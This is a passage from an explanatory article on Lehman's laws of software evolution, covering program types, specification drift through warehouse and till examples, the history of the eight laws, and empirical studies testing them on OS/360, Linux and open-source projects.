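# Lehman's laws of software evolution, and whether the objectives of AI agents must keep changing

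## How did Lehman classify programs, and what is specification drift?

Lehman's laws of software evolution are eight general statements about how computer programs change while people use them. Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who worked at IBM and later at Imperial College London, formulated them between 1974 and 1996. The best known is that software doing a job in the real world must keep changing, or it will satisfy its users less and less. Lehman restricted this law to what he called E-type programs. He contrasted these with S-type programs, which need only satisfy a fixed written specification. If general AI agents, which take many kinds of task in ordinary language and act through software tools, are E-type programs, the written statements of what they should do will also go out of date.

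### From OS/360 to three types of program

Lehman's laws grew out of a nine-month study of how IBM produced its programs, which he carried out in 1968 and 1969, according to *Software Evolution* (2003), a retrospective he wrote with his later collaborator Juan Ramil. The data that prompted the research came from OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 mainframes, which IBM issued in successive releases. According to Lehman and Ramil's 2001 workshop paper, *Evolution in Software and Related Areas*, people in the trade first publicly discussed the cost of continually changing software at a 1968 conference in Garmisch, and they called this work "maintenance".

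Lehman took figures from successive releases of the system, such as the number of modules (separate pieces of code) in each, and derived very simple models that he hoped managers could use for planning. The system grew along a nearly straight line up to release 19, with a small ripple. Release 20 added far more than any earlier release, and growth became unstable. Lehman and his IBM colleague László Belady described the method as working from the outside in, in their 1976 article *A model of large program development*. They started with the available data and tried to deduce what had happened between releases, and they conceded that they might not have found all the variables that mattered.

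As data on other systems came in, their growth trends turned out to resemble one another. This regularity was puzzling because managers decide what goes into a release under the pressures of the moment, with varying budgets and staff, so one would expect growth to differ widely between systems and companies. Lehman and Belady inferred that a common process drove the trends, involving feedback between the software, the organisation that changed it and the people who used it.

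That left open which programs the process applied to, and their first answer was large ones. An early wording of the first law, quoted in a University of Washington lecture slide, *Laws of Program Evolution*, begins "A large program that is used". Lehman and Ramil (2001), in *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management*, explain why Lehman grew unhappy with this. Programmers commonly called a program large if it exceeded some figure such as 100,000 lines of code, and any such figure is arbitrary. In 1979 he tried an organisational definition, under which a program is large if at least two groups within a management structure helped design, develop or maintain it. The need to coordinate two groups could by itself account for many of the patterns in the data, but this definition still tied the need for change to the program's size or to how its makers were organised.

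In 1980 Lehman stopped classifying programs by size and instead sorted them by their relation to the world, into types S, P and E. Size is a poor guide to whether a program will need revision. A hundred-line payroll script needs revision whenever tax rates change, while a huge program that computes digits of pi gives nobody a reason to revise what it computes.

### Checking a program against a document and against the world

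Stating the types exactly requires four terms. A *requirement* is an effect that users or other affected people want in the world. A *specification* is a written statement of what a system must do, which someone can check the system against. The *environment* is the part of the world where people use the system, including those people and any other systems it interacts with. Lehman calls this the operational domain. An *assumption* is anything a specification or program takes to be true of its environment, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

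Suppose a warehouse sells eight crates of a product a day. The requirement is to keep the shelf stocked without tying up money in surplus stock. An analyst learns that the supplier delivers in five days and specifies a program that sends the supplier an order when stock falls to 40 crates. The environment includes the staff, the supplier and the shops that buy from the warehouse. The figure of 40 is five days multiplied by eight crates a day, so it assumes that both the delivery time and the rate of sales will hold. The specification may not state either assumption. A program that meets the specification will keep the shelf stocked if both assumptions are true, but can let it run empty if either is false.

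Engineers therefore check software in two ways. *Verification* compares the program with its specification, for example by checking that it sends an order at 40. *Validation* compares the working system with what its users need, for example by checking that the shelf stays stocked. A program can pass either check and fail the other. Lehman's 1980 paper, *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution*, allows for an E-type program that is "formally correct but useless", and for one that violates its stated specification yet serves its users quite well. The program types differ in which check determines whether a program is acceptable.

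### The three types

An **S-type program** is judged only by verification, which checks whether it satisfies, in the mathematical sense, a fixed formal specification. Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017), a summary that quotes heavily from the 1980 paper, gives Lehman's examples: finding the lowest common multiple of two integers, the "dining philosophers" (a standard exercise in sharing resources without deadlock) and the eight queens puzzle.

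The eight queens puzzle is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. If each column holds one queen and q(i) is the row of the queen in column i, the complete specification is that q(i) ≠ q(j) and |q(i) − q(j)| ≠ j − i for every pair of columns i < j. The first condition keeps queens out of the same row, and the second keeps them off the same diagonal. If a program prints 1, 5, 8, 6, 3, 7, 2, 4, anyone can confirm that the answer is right by checking the 28 pairs of columns, and no later event will make it wrong. A programmer may still rewrite the program to make it clearer or faster, provided the relation between input and output stays the same. Lehman and Ramil call any property the specification leaves out, such as the typeface of the printout, a "don't care", meaning that the program may have it or lack it.

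They compare such a specification to a contract. The prospective users accept it as a complete definition of their problem, and the supplier fulfills the contract by delivering a program that satisfies it, even if the results disappoint. Disappointed users need a new specification, and any program that satisfies it counts as new, even if the supplier makes it by editing the old one. Calling it a new program is partly a convention. Lehman and Ramil class compilers, which translate programming languages into machine instructions, as S-type because their makers now generally specify them formally, and compilers change whenever the language changes. So S-type software can change, but somebody must first decide on the change and rewrite the specification.

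A **P-type program** addresses a problem that people can state precisely but solve only approximately, so they judge the program by how well it works in practice. Lehman's example is chess, where the rules and the definition of the best move are both exact. Each finished position has a value: 1 for a White win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a Black win. Earlier positions are valued by working backwards from these results. A position's value is the highest White can reach in one move if it is White's turn, or the lowest Black can reach if it is Black's. The best move is one that leads to the position with the best value for the player making it. This procedure, called minimax, formally specifies the best move.

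Nobody can compute the best move in chess from its exact definition. With about thirty legal moves in a typical position, a game of forty moves a side can unfold in some 30^80 ways, or roughly 10^118. A practical program looks a limited number of moves ahead and estimates the value of the positions it reaches from such things as the pieces left on the board. Verifying it against the exact definition would be pointless, because every practical program fails. Programmers instead judge it by how well it plays. When it plays badly, they revise the estimate or the search, while the rules of chess and the definition of the best move stay the same.

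An **E-type program** carries out a human or social activity, and people judge it by the results it delivers in use. Lehman's examples include operating systems, business administration, stock trading and inventory management. In the warehouse, even stating the problem takes judgement. The sales manager and the accountant will disagree about how many empty shelves a month are tolerable and how much idle stock is too much, and no derivation can settle the matter. Their opinions may change once they have watched the program run, and suppliers and customers change their habits for reasons unrelated to it. Verifying such a program is at best a means to good results in use. A proof that the software sends an order at 40 crates is useful only while 40 is a sensible number.

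Lehman and Ramil report that the definition of E-type programs broadened over time. In 1980 it covered programs that "mechanise a human or societal activity"; later versions included all programs that operate in the real world or address a problem or activity there. Under the broader definition, most of the software that businesses depend on is E-type.

### How a program comes to contain a model of its own effects

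In his 1980 scheme, Lehman regarded every program as a model. He called it "a model of a model within a theory", where the theory describes only a simplified picture of part of the world. In the warehouse example, the analyst keeps only stock, sales and deliveries, settles on a theory of how these are related, and uses that theory to describe a system that would keep the shelf full. The programmer then turns the description into code. Each step discards detail, but the code still represents a warehouse.

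The analysis was done before the warehouse had the program. Once the program is running, the staff stop counting crates by eye and plan their day around the orders it generates. Shops notice that the product is always available, so they stop keeping reserves and order smaller amounts more often. The supplier arranges its deliveries to fit the new pattern of orders. Sales and delivery times, on which the figure of 40 was based, now depend partly on the program. An accurate description of the warehouse would have to include the program and its effects on the staff, the shops and the supplier.

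This is what Lehman meant when he wrote that an E-type program is part of the world it models, and that "conceptually at least" it contains elements that model itself and the consequences of its execution. The qualification is needed because few inventory programs have any code that represents their own influence. But a program without such code is still built on the assumption that it has no influence, and that assumption starts to fail on the first day of use. Lehman's 1996 paper *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* states that developing, installing and operating the software changes the application and its environment, and so creates a mismatch between the two and the software. Some of the pressure for change therefore comes from the program's own success, and a better analyst could not have removed all of it in advance.

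By contrast, a chess program cannot change what counts as checkmate. It may change how people play, and its programmers may then have to improve it to compete with better-prepared opponents.

### S-type parts inside E-type systems

Lehman held that E-type systems consist of S-type parts. In the 1980 paper he asserted that one can always keep dividing a P-type or E-type system until programmers can implement every module as an S-type program. Lehman and Ramil call these modules the bricks from which people build larger systems. They recommend dividing systems this way because a programmer with a precise specification for one small task has less occasion to make private assumptions about the world. Such assumptions become properties of the program although nobody agreed to them and usually nobody recorded them.

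In the warehouse software, one component might compute the size of an order from the number of crates in stock (h), the number already on order (o), a reorder level (L) and a target (T) above L. Its specification is to return T − (h + o) if h + o ≤ L, and zero otherwise. A programmer can prove that a few lines of code do exactly this for all whole numbers, and the proof holds permanently.

Now the supplier decides to sell only full pallets of 48 crates. The brick still returns orders for 60 or 75 crates, which the supplier rejects, so somebody has to write a new specification that rounds to a multiple of 48. The code had no error before or after the supplier's decision. Lehman and Ramil write that S-type bricks in an operational system "acquire E-type characteristics". They conclude that restricting the laws to E-type systems exempts very little in practice, since most programmers write modules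 for systems that people will run.

Their argument also shows that the classification describes a program together with its use, which the label "S-type program" tends to obscure. The order-size routine is S-type in a textbook but acquires E-type characteristics in the warehouse, even though the code is identical, because people apply a different standard of acceptance to it. One therefore cannot determine a program's type just by reading its source code.

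Dividing a system into bricks has a limit as well, because every brick can be correct and its proof sound while the choice of bricks rests on a view of the warehouse that was mistaken or is no longer true. Formal methods establish that the parts match their descriptions, but the people who wrote those descriptions and the people who use the system must still judge whether the whole is useful.

### Where the scheme is unsettled

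Accounts of type P are inconsistent. In the 1980 paper, the chess example has an exact problem with an approximate solution, but elsewhere in the paper Lehman wrote that the problem statement for P-type programs can in general "no longer be precise", because it models a real situation full of unknowns and arbitrary criteria. On that description, type P is hard to tell from type E. In *Rules and Tools*, Lehman and Ramil merged it into the other two types and considered it no further. In their workshop paper of the same year, however, they argued that programs such as chess players fit neither S nor E and that the type "must be retained" for completeness. They then set it aside, reasoning that a P-type program in real use acquires the E-type need for change. The University of Washington slide describes P-type programs as precisely specified, with efficiency as the challenge, and gives sorting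 as the example. But sorting has a complete formal specification that ordinary programs satisfy exactly, so by Lehman's criterion it belongs under S.

This matters little for the laws themselves, since both 2001 papers leave P-type programs out of the discussion. The type is still worth keeping because chess is the scheme's clearest example of a goal that stays fixed while people revise everything about the program's method, and a division into S and E alone has no obvious place for that.

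Sources differ on what the letters S and E stand for. Lehman chose S for "specification", but Shari Lawrence Pfleeger, a writer on software engineering, took it to mean "static". Expressions of Change derives E from "embedded", after Lehman's remark that an E-type program is embedded in the world it models. Lehman and Ramil derive it from the program's need to be continually "evolved".

Whether the first law can be tested depends on how E-type programs are defined. If an E-type program is by definition one that must evolve, then the law that E-type programs must keep changing is true by definition, and no measurement could count against it. If an E-type program is one embedded in a human activity, the law makes the testable claim that such programs, left unchanged, satisfy their users less over time. Any test of the laws should use the second definition. Lehman and Ramil acknowledged that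 the definitions of S and E still needed to be made precise, and they planned to begin a formal theory of software evolution by doing so. The matter was still open five years later, when Cook, Harrison and colleagues, including Lehman, re-examined the foundations of the scheme and revised it in *Evolution in Software Systems* (2006).

### Specification drift

Lehman and Ramil object to the word "maintenance" because software does not wear out. Maintaining a machine means repairing wear and returning it to something near its original condition, but a program that nobody has touched for ten years is already in its original condition. They attribute the deterioration that users sense to a change in the purpose for which people acquired the software, a change in the environment, new technology or a competing product. Often an outside event has made an assumption false, but the software still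 reflects it. On this account, programmers maintain the validity of the assumptions.

*Specification drift* is a growing mismatch between a specification and what people need from the system in its present environment. It can happen without any change to the specification. Suppose the warehouse's supplier moves its plant abroad and delivery now takes twelve days. The program still sends its order at 40 crates, which last five days, so the shelf is then empty for seven. Every test that compares the program with its specification still passes because neither has changed, so verification cannot detect drift.

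Two other faults can produce the same empty shelf. A programmer may have typed 4 where the specification has 40, so that the code departs from its specification. Verification is the way to find this error. Or the analyst may have overlooked that sales double every December. The specification was then already wrong when the warehouse accepted it, and no later change in the world caused the fault.

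Lehman drew a similar distinction in 1996 between two sources of demand for change, which he assigned to different laws. The first is that budgets, deadlines and limited understanding force developers to leave things out of the original specification, and the omissions later irritate users, who want them fixed. The second is that changes in the environment invalidate assumptions the developers built in. Only the second is drift, so a count of how often programmers change a system will include both unless someone sorts the changes by cause.

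In principle, drift can be distinguished from an original mistake by asking whether the specification would have served its users on the day they accepted it. But if nobody recorded the assumption of five-day delivery, an investigator ten years later cannot easily tell whether the analyst was right at the time. Drift can also come from the users themselves. Lehman observed that users grow more perceptive and demanding, and that alternative products raise their standards, so they may become dissatisfied with a system whose surroundings have hardly changed. This fits the definition of drift because what they need from the system has changed, although an engineer and a customer may disagree about whether the customer needs a new feature or merely wants it.

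The faults can also overlap. A warehouse manager tired of empty shelves may have a programmer raise the reorder level from 40 to 96, which is twelve days of sales, without either of them updating the specification. The shelf fills up again, but anyone who verifies the program will correctly report that it departs from its specification, and may recommend changing the level back to 40.

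## What do Lehman's eight laws say?

Raising the warehouse manager's reorder level from 40 to 96 removes one false assumption. Lehman's laws describe what happens over the following years, as a program's owners make hundreds of such changes or put them off. The table lists the laws in the order Lehman numbered them. It paraphrases Lehman and Ramil's 2001 wording and uses their dates.

| No. | Name | Date | Paraphrase |
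|---|---|---|---|
| I | Continuing change | 1974 | People must keep adapting an E-type system, or it becomes less and less satisfactory in use. |
| II | Increasing complexity | 1974 | As people change an E-type system, it becomes more complex unless they work to prevent this. |
| III | Self-regulation | 1974 | The process by which an E-type system changes regulates itself. |
| IV | Conservation of organisational stability | 1978 | The average rate of work on a system tends to stay constant over its life, or over long stretches of it. |
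| V | Conservation of familiarity | 1978 | The amount by which a system grows from one release to the next tends to decline. |
| VI | Continuing growth | 1991 | Developers must keep adding functions to keep users satisfied. |
| VII | Declining quality | 1996 | Unless developers rigorously adapt a system to changes in its environment, its quality will appear to decline. |
| VIII | Feedback system | 1996 | The process of changing an E-type system is a feedback system with many levels, loops and participants. |

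### From three laws to eight

Lehman announced the first three laws in his inaugural lecture at Imperial College in 1974, based on evidence from one system, OS/360. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) traces the later wordings through four decades of literature. Data from more systems led Lehman to revise the three laws and add two more by 1978, and he reworded the third, fourth and fifth around 1980. A 1991 footnote mentioned the need for a sixth law, which he stated in full only in 1996, along with the seventh and eighth. The idea behind the eighth dates from 1972, when he and Belady described the growth of OS/360 as typical of a feedback process. In 1996 Lehman decided there might be some benefit in calling this a law.

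Lehman's own papers are inconsistent about the laws' dates. *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman, Ramil and colleagues, 1997) dates the fourth, fifth and sixth laws to 1980, but the fourth and fifth already appear in the 1978 wording that Herraiz and colleagues reproduce.

The changes to the first law matter more, because they altered what would count as evidence against it. Under the 1974 version, a system in use "undergoes continuing change until it becomes more economical to replace it", so a program that people used for twenty years without changing it would have been a counterexample. The 1978 version added an alternative, that the program changes "or becomes progressively less useful". After that, an unchanged program counted against the law only if it stayed as useful as before.

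In 1980 Lehman narrowed the law to a program that "reflects some other reality", which is close to the definition of type E. Rickard's blog post *Laws of Software Evolution* quotes this wording. By 1996 the law named E-type programs explicitly and had become a statement of what people must do. "Satisfactory" had also replaced "useful", which changed the test from what the program can do to what its users think of it. Users' satisfaction can't be measured by counting modules or releases. The clause about replacement was dropped too, so the current wording no longer mentions the point at which owners stop adapting a system and build a new one.

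### Continuing change and continuing growth

The first law concerns outside events that make a program's assumptions false. Every program rests on assumptions because a real activity has, as Lehman and Ramil put it, an unlimited number of properties, and the builders can represent only some of them. They may choose well for the day the program goes into use, but then more people start using it, some for jobs nobody had in mind, and they ask for changes.

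Lehman compared this with the growth of an organism, except that an organism grows mainly because of pressures inside it, while the pressure on software comes from the mismatch between the program and the activity it supports. He also thought people notice such a mismatch sooner in software than in other things they build, and tolerate it less. That might explain why continual maintenance seems peculiar to software, even though roads and offices also go out of date.

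Under the sixth law, continuing growth, a system grows because its developers left functions out of the original design, even without an outside event. Suppose a company builds a till for a shop but runs out of money before it can add split payments. When two customers want to share a bill, the cashier divides it with a pocket calculator. This becomes maddening when it happens forty times a day, and the shop eventually asks the company to add the calculation to the till. In Lehman's account, E-type systems grow largely by taking over work that people had been doing by hand. There is always more to add, because the developers chose a finite number of functions from an unlimited set.

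The two laws overlap in practice. Lehman and Ramil admit that it may be difficult to tell which law a particular change belongs to, and Godfrey and German, in *On the Evolution of Lehman's Laws*, regard the sixth as partly a corollary of the first, since adapting a program often means adding code. The distinction is still useful because only some changes make a program bigger, and a bigger program is harder to change. If the tax rate changes, a programmer can replace one number in the till's program, but supporting split payments means adding code.

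### Why each change makes the next one harder

Lehman first called the second law the law of increasing entropy, meaning that a system's structure becomes more disordered, but he had replaced "entropy" with "complexity" by 1978. Part of the argument for the law is that a program with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts that could affect each other. Ten parts make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of possible interactions. Lehman and Ramil infer that the work of fitting new parts to old ones and the chance that two parts rest on incompatible assumptions both tend to grow as n squared.

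This figure is an upper limit rather than a forecast, because most pairs of parts in a well-designed program never interact. If twenty parts communicate only through one shared interface, there are twenty connections to maintain instead of 190. Godfrey and German give the example of Linux, where device drivers (programs that operate particular pieces of hardware) made up more than 60% of the source code of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Drivers are mostly independent of one another and communicate with the rest of the kernel through a narrow interface, so adding a hundred more may complicate the system very little.

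Other causes of complexity have less to do with numbers. A program's designers usually half expected the first changes to it, and the design has room for them. Later changes conflict with the design. By then some of the designers have left, and whoever makes the change must work out from the code how it will affect the rest of the program. Each change therefore takes longer, and the programmer is more likely to get it wrong.

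The law has an exception, since developers can work to keep complexity down by restructuring the code, deleting parts that nobody uses and updating the documentation. Lehman calls this *anti-regressive* work, because it stops the system from getting worse, and contrasts it with *progressive* work, which adds something users want. Anti-regressive work is hard to get funded because it costs money now, users see nothing for it, and the benefit is that some future change will be cheaper.

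Lehman and Ramil call the choice between adding functions and cleaning up the system a paradox. If a company puts all its programmers on new functions, complexity rises and they get slower. If it moves half of them to cleaning up, only half are left to add functions. Growth slows either way, but the company that cleans up still has a system it can change.

### Why quality will "appear" to decline

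The seventh law follows from the ones just described. Developers must alter the program when its environment changes and enlarge it to fill omissions, and both kinds of work add complexity. The program's quality can therefore decline if its owner leaves it alone or changes it badly.

Suppose the shop's till adds a sales tax of 20%, so an item priced at 100 before tax costs the customer 120, and the shop passes 20 to the tax office. Then the government raises the rate to 22%. Nobody changes the till's code, so it still charges 120, while the shop now owes 22 and loses 2 on every such sale. Cashiers start correcting the total by hand. Meanwhile, the shop across the road installs a till that takes payment from a phone in two seconds, and customers begin to complain that the first shop's till is slow, although it takes exactly as long as it did last year.

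This is why Lehman wrote that quality will "appear" to decline. He held that a product's quality must ultimately relate to its users' satisfaction. Quality in this sense depends on the code, its surroundings and what people expect, so it can fall while the code stays the same. An engineer who measured the till's quality by counting faults in the code would find no decline.

The word "appear" is not ideal because it covers two different things. Customers who complain about speed are making a comparison, so one could fairly say that the till only seems worse, but the lost tax is real money. *In memory of Professor Meir (Manny) Lehman* (Madhavji, 2011), a set of memorial lecture slides, includes a version of the law without "appear", in which quality declines. That version suits the tax example better, but it hides the possibility that the code has no fault.

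People also judge quality differently depending on their role. Users think of speed and reliability, as Lehman and Ramil observe, while a chief executive thinks of profit, market share and the cost of support. So a system's quality can be declining for one group while remaining good for another.

Now suppose the shop does have the till adapted. A programmer finds the number 20 in the code, changes it to 22 and tests a sale. The till charges 122, which is correct. The next morning a customer returns an item bought the week before for 120, and the till pays out 122. The refund routine calculates the tax from the same number, which works only if the rate hasn't changed since the sale. The rate had never changed before, and nobody had written this assumption down. A proper repair means storing the tax rate with every sale, which takes new code and new data, and somebody must still decide what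 to do about old receipts that lack the rate.

In OS/360, a larger case, net growth stayed below about 400 modules in nearly every release, according to Belady and Lehman, but three releases exceeded that level. The first was so poor that IBM had to follow it with an unplanned clean-up release. The other two brought long delays and disappointing performance, and after the last of them, release 20, the operating system split into at least two separate systems. These releases show that a company can spend heavily on adapting a system and leave its users worse off for a while, though three releases of one product are too few to establish whether size, haste or something else caused the problems.

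Lehman explained the decline differently in two papers. In 1996 he attributed it mainly to assumptions that have become false and to users who have come to expect more, but in 2001 he and Ramil concluded that the underlying cause appears to be growing complexity. The remedy depends on the cause. Changing the till's rate from 20% to 22% would correct an outdated assumption but would not help with code so tangled that every repair breaks something else. Tidying that code would not update the rate. Tangled code does make outdated assumptions more likely, because people put off changes that they expect to go wrong.

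### Growth, restraint and feedback

A process has feedback when its results influence what happens next. Positive feedback strengthens a change and negative feedback dampens it. In his eighth law, Lehman claims that software changes through many feedback loops at once, running between programmers, managers, sales staff and users.

In the positive loop, a new function makes the system useful for more jobs, and people who try it on those jobs discover that they want more functions. The negative loop begins when the developers try to keep up. Belady and Lehman thought they could see both loops in the ripple in OS/360's growth. As growth sped up, the quality of design, coding and testing fell, and documentation lagged behind. Eventually IBM had to issue a release that consisted mostly of corrections and rewriting, during which the system hardly grew and might even shrink. Then demand for new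 functions drove growth again. Managers also restrain growth by cutting the contents of a release when they hear that it is late or full of faults.

Lehman used this picture to explain why better tools so often disappoint. A high-level programming language, which lets programmers write in terms closer to the problem than to the machine, might by his account make coding three to five times faster. But if coding is a fifth of the total work, even a fivefold gain saves only 16% of the total. Feedback can then reduce the saving. Faster coding sends more changes to the testers, who find more faults, and managers respond by letting fewer changes into the next release. On this view, managers have less control over a system's long-term course than they suppose, although each of their decisions has a local effect.

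Godfrey and German suggest that the eighth law should have come first, because its themes run through all the others. It serves as an explanation of the patterns that the other seven describe. Lehman reported in 1996 that he and his collaborators could easily invent plausible examples of feedback in a typical software company, but had more trouble finding examples from actual projects.

The third, fourth and fifth laws describe the steady patterns that such loops should produce. Under the third, self-regulation, measures such as growth per release fluctuate around a trend. The fourth law is that the rate of work stays roughly constant. Lehman considered it the most counterintuitive of the eight, because most people believe that managers set the level of effort. He argued that managers cannot hire skills that are not available, and that extra staff can slow a project down by giving everyone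 more people to talk to. The fifth law is based on the time that developers and users need to get to know a changed system. In 1980 Lehman took this to mean that the content of successive releases stays constant on average, but by 2001 the law was that growth tends to decline. These three laws have little direct bearing on specification drift, and later measurements have cast more doubt on them than on the other five.

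### In what sense are they laws?

Critics objected to the word "law" from the start. They argued that programs change because people decide to change them, and people could decide otherwise. If a company trained its programmers to behave differently, the supposed law would stop holding. Others complained that Lehman had generalised from one manufacturer, one operating system and the technology of one decade.

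Lehman answered that human involvement was what justified the word "law". The regularities come from customers, managers and markets, which lie outside software engineering, so developers have to accept them as an external force. A programmer can choose how to code the new tax rate but has no say in whether the government raises it. Lehman and colleagues wrote that overcoming such forces would require expertise in management, sociology and the dynamics of organisations, not just better programming.

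Lehman and Ramil support this by comparing it to supply and demand. Buyers and sellers all make their own decisions, yet the economist William Baumol, whom they quote, called the resulting forces "so powerful that they constantly break through all barriers erected for their suppression". If a city caps rents well below what tenants would pay, it should expect more people to look for flats than there are flats to let. Likewise, if the shop's owner forbids further changes to the till, the cashiers will go on keeping a calculator beside it.

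The reply works well for the first, second and seventh laws, which contain an "unless" or an "or else". Developers are free to do the work or neglect it, and these laws describe only what happens if they neglect it. If a company trains its programmers to restructure their code every month and complexity stops rising, it has met the condition in the second law without refuting it. The critics have a better case against the third, fourth and fifth laws, which have no such condition. These laws amount to a prediction that thousands of separate decisions will average out into a steady pattern, and a company that organised its work differently might well break that pattern.

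Supply and demand is also a flattering comparison, since economists can usually tell which way a price will move and can often measure by how much. Madhavji, a software engineering researcher who had worked on the subject with Lehman, made a more modest one. In his slides, he concedes that the laws are not precise mathematical relations between observable quantities and were never meant to be. He likens them to Say's law in economics, roughly the principle that supply creates its own demand, which may need modifying for particular situations. Economists have argued about Say's law for two centuries, so the comparison lends Lehman's laws little authority. Lehman admitted in 1996 that "a strong intuition" had played a part in his choice of the word "law". By 2005, according to Madhavji's slides, Lehman was describing the laws as "initial hypotheses subject to change".

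## Do measurements of real software support the laws?

Researchers have tested Lehman's laws on thousands of programs. Two of the eight have held up almost everywhere. Developers keep changing software that people use (continuing change), and it keeps getting bigger (continuing growth). The laws that predict a steady rate of work or restrained growth have often failed, and results for complexity and quality vary with the measure. The law of continuing change matters most for specification drift, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because none of these studies measured how satisfied people were with a program that nobody was changing.

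### The first evidence

Lehman's data on OS/360 were a few figures for each release, such as its date, the number of modules, how many of them IBM had added or changed, and what the work had cost. The figures looked random when plotted against time. Herraiz and colleagues report that when Lehman averaged them, some grew smoothly and others stayed about constant, and those averages suggested the laws about steady trends.

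Derek Jones, who writes the blog *The Shape of Code*, argues that nobody would give this dataset a second look today. It has 19 points, but some of the early graphs show only 18, and some values differ between graphs. Jones adds that Lehman acknowledged in later papers that his work contains no statistical analysis of the data. The criticism is fair for the laws about trends, which rest on such figures, but it weakens the first law less because Lehman also supported that law with an argument about assumptions.

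Between 1996 and 2001, Lehman and his colleagues gathered more data in the FEAST (Feedback, Evolution And Software Technology) projects. The data covered the core of an ICL operating system, a Logica banking transaction system, a Matra-BAe defence system and a Lucent real-time system. These programs did very different jobs, yet Lehman and Ramil found that they changed over the long term in broadly similar ways, much as OS/360 had.

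Turski, working within FEAST, expressed the pattern as a formula. If a system has S modules and a release takes effort E, the next release has S + E/S² modules. The S² reflects the possible interactions between modules. A system that gains 40 modules in one release when it has 1,000 would gain only 10 from the same effort when it has 2,000. Over many releases, size grows as the cube root of the release number, so a system needs about eight times as many releases to reach twice the size.

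Accounts of which laws FEAST supported conflict. Herraiz and colleagues mention one FEAST paper that confirmed every law except the second and another that left out the fifth and seventh. Near the end of the work, Lehman and Ramil wrote that six laws were in general consistent with the data. They were still investigating the fourth, and the data "neither supported nor negated" the seventh, declining quality. Even for the six, "consistent" is a modest claim. Gradually slowing growth fits Turski's formula, but a company losing interest in a product would produce much the same curve.

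### Does growth slow as a program gets bigger?

Outsiders could check the prediction about growth more easily than the rest of Lehman's theory, because they needed only the size of each release. Lawrence (1982), in *An Examination of Evolution Dynamics*, applied statistical tests to systems that included four operating systems and three batch-processing systems, following them for three to nine years. Growth from one release to the next looked random, and the number of modules that developers handled per day varied so much that Lawrence rejected the idea of a constant work rate. Lehman and Ramil objected that Lawrence had not addressed the problem of applying such tests to very small data sets. Their objection was reasonable, because a test on a few releases can easily miss a real trend, but Lehman had inferred his own trends from equally small data sets.

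In a 1988 doctoral thesis, Pirzada suggested that the answer depends on who develops the software. Pirzada compared three families of the operating system Unix: nine research versions from 1971 to 1987, the academic versions from Berkeley up to 1986, and the commercially supported versions from 1983 to 1986. All three families kept growing. The commercial family's growth slowed, as the laws predicted, but the research family grew rapidly and the academic family's growth accelerated. Pirzada blamed commercial pressure for the slower growth and the deterioration of the code, and proposed restricting the third law to commercial software. Lehman and Ramil later rejected this. The commercial releases cover only three years, a short period compared with the sixteen years of research versions.

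In 2000, Godfrey and Tu reported that the growth of Linux was speeding up as well. Across 96 releases of its kernel from the previous six years, the code had grown roughly with the square of time, from about 200,000 lines to more than two million. Lehman called Linux an anomaly and questioned the comparison, because Godfrey and Tu had counted lines of code and used calendar dates, while he counted modules and numbered the releases 1, 2, 3 and so on.

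Whether size is measured in lines or modules seems to matter little. Lehman and colleagues had argued that the number of lines a programmer needs for a given function is largely a matter of taste and habit. Godfrey and Tu preferred lines because modules vary greatly in size and can grow without their number changing. Herraiz and colleagues cite several comparisons, some covering thousands of systems, in which the two measures gave comparable results.

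The choice between counting releases and counting days matters much more. Suppose a program gains 12 modules every month. With one release a month, each release adds 12. If the developers switch to four releases a month, each adds 3, and a graph of program size against release number becomes a quarter as steep, as though growth had slowed.

Neamtiu, Xie and Chen (2011), in *Towards a better understanding of software evolution*, tested growth by both release number and calendar time, using 705 releases of nine open-source C programs, including the mail server Sendmail and the database SQLite. The module counts of all nine programs fitted Turski's cube-root curve when measured against release number, but only two programs followed the corresponding pattern for growth per day. Calendar time is the better choice for studying specification drift, because a government changes a tax rate on a particular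 date, regardless of which software release a till is running.

A whole program can also grow differently from its parts. If every part grows by 1,000 lines a year and developers start one new part each year, the total after n years is 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2 lines, which rises roughly with the square of n although no part is speeding up. Something similar seems to have happened in Linux. *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution* (Israeli and Feitelson, 2010) examined 810 versions released between March 1994 and August 2008. Growth accelerated until the 2.5 series and was closer to a straight line in 2.6, when the developers also changed how they issued releases. Herraiz and colleagues describe the earlier curve as a set of straight segments that add up to an accelerating total.

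To get a more general answer, Koch studied 8,621 projects on SourceForge, a site that hosts open-source software. Around 40% grew faster and faster, and these were usually large projects with many contributors. The others grew in a straight line or slowed down, but they are weak evidence for Lehman because 67.5% of all the projects had only one developer, and many projects on SourceForge have been abandoned. An abandoned project stops changing in size, so a fitted curve shows slowing growth even if complexity never held the developers back. Herraiz and colleagues therefore give weight only to the large, active projects, and conclude that most of those accelerated.

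Not all long-lived open-source software grows at an increasing rate, though. Neamtiu and colleagues fitted each program's size in lines to the formula a·xⁿ + b, where x is the number of days since the project began. An n below 1 means that growth slowed, as it did in seven of the nine programs. Samba, which lets Windows and Unix machines work together, had an n of 2.3 and went from 5,514 lines to more than a million in 15 years. Growth in one of the seven, the internet name server BIND, looks slower than it was because its developers rewrote two components and the program shrank by nearly 50,000 lines. Jones similarly objects that the laws suit systems that grow steadily but don't apply to some that developers rewrite completely.

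None of the nine programs passed the tests for a constant work rate or for restrained growth from release to release. The first work-rate test compared the actual number of changes per day with an imaginary series that had the same average and never varied. This was stricter than Lehman's claim, which was only that the average tends to stay constant, even if the individual figures vary widely. Israeli and Feitelson read the law more loosely and found some support for it. The number of people working on Linux grew a great deal, but the fraction of files they handled in each release was fairly stable. Vasa, who studied 40 large open-source systems in 2010, found support for the third and fifth laws but not for the fourth.

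These three laws may describe organisations with a fixed staff rather than software in general. Gonzalez-Barahona, Robles and colleagues (2013), in *Studying the laws of software evolution in a long-lived FLOSS project*, followed glibc, a library of standard functions for C programs, from 1991 to 2011. For most of that time, six or fewer people were adding code, and from 1995 to 2005 the library grew at a nearly constant rate of about 7,500 lines a month. Linux's growth could accelerate because the project kept attracting developers. Laws that depend on a limited supply of staff have been least accurate for projects that volunteers and other companies' employees can join freely.

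### Do complexity and quality get worse?

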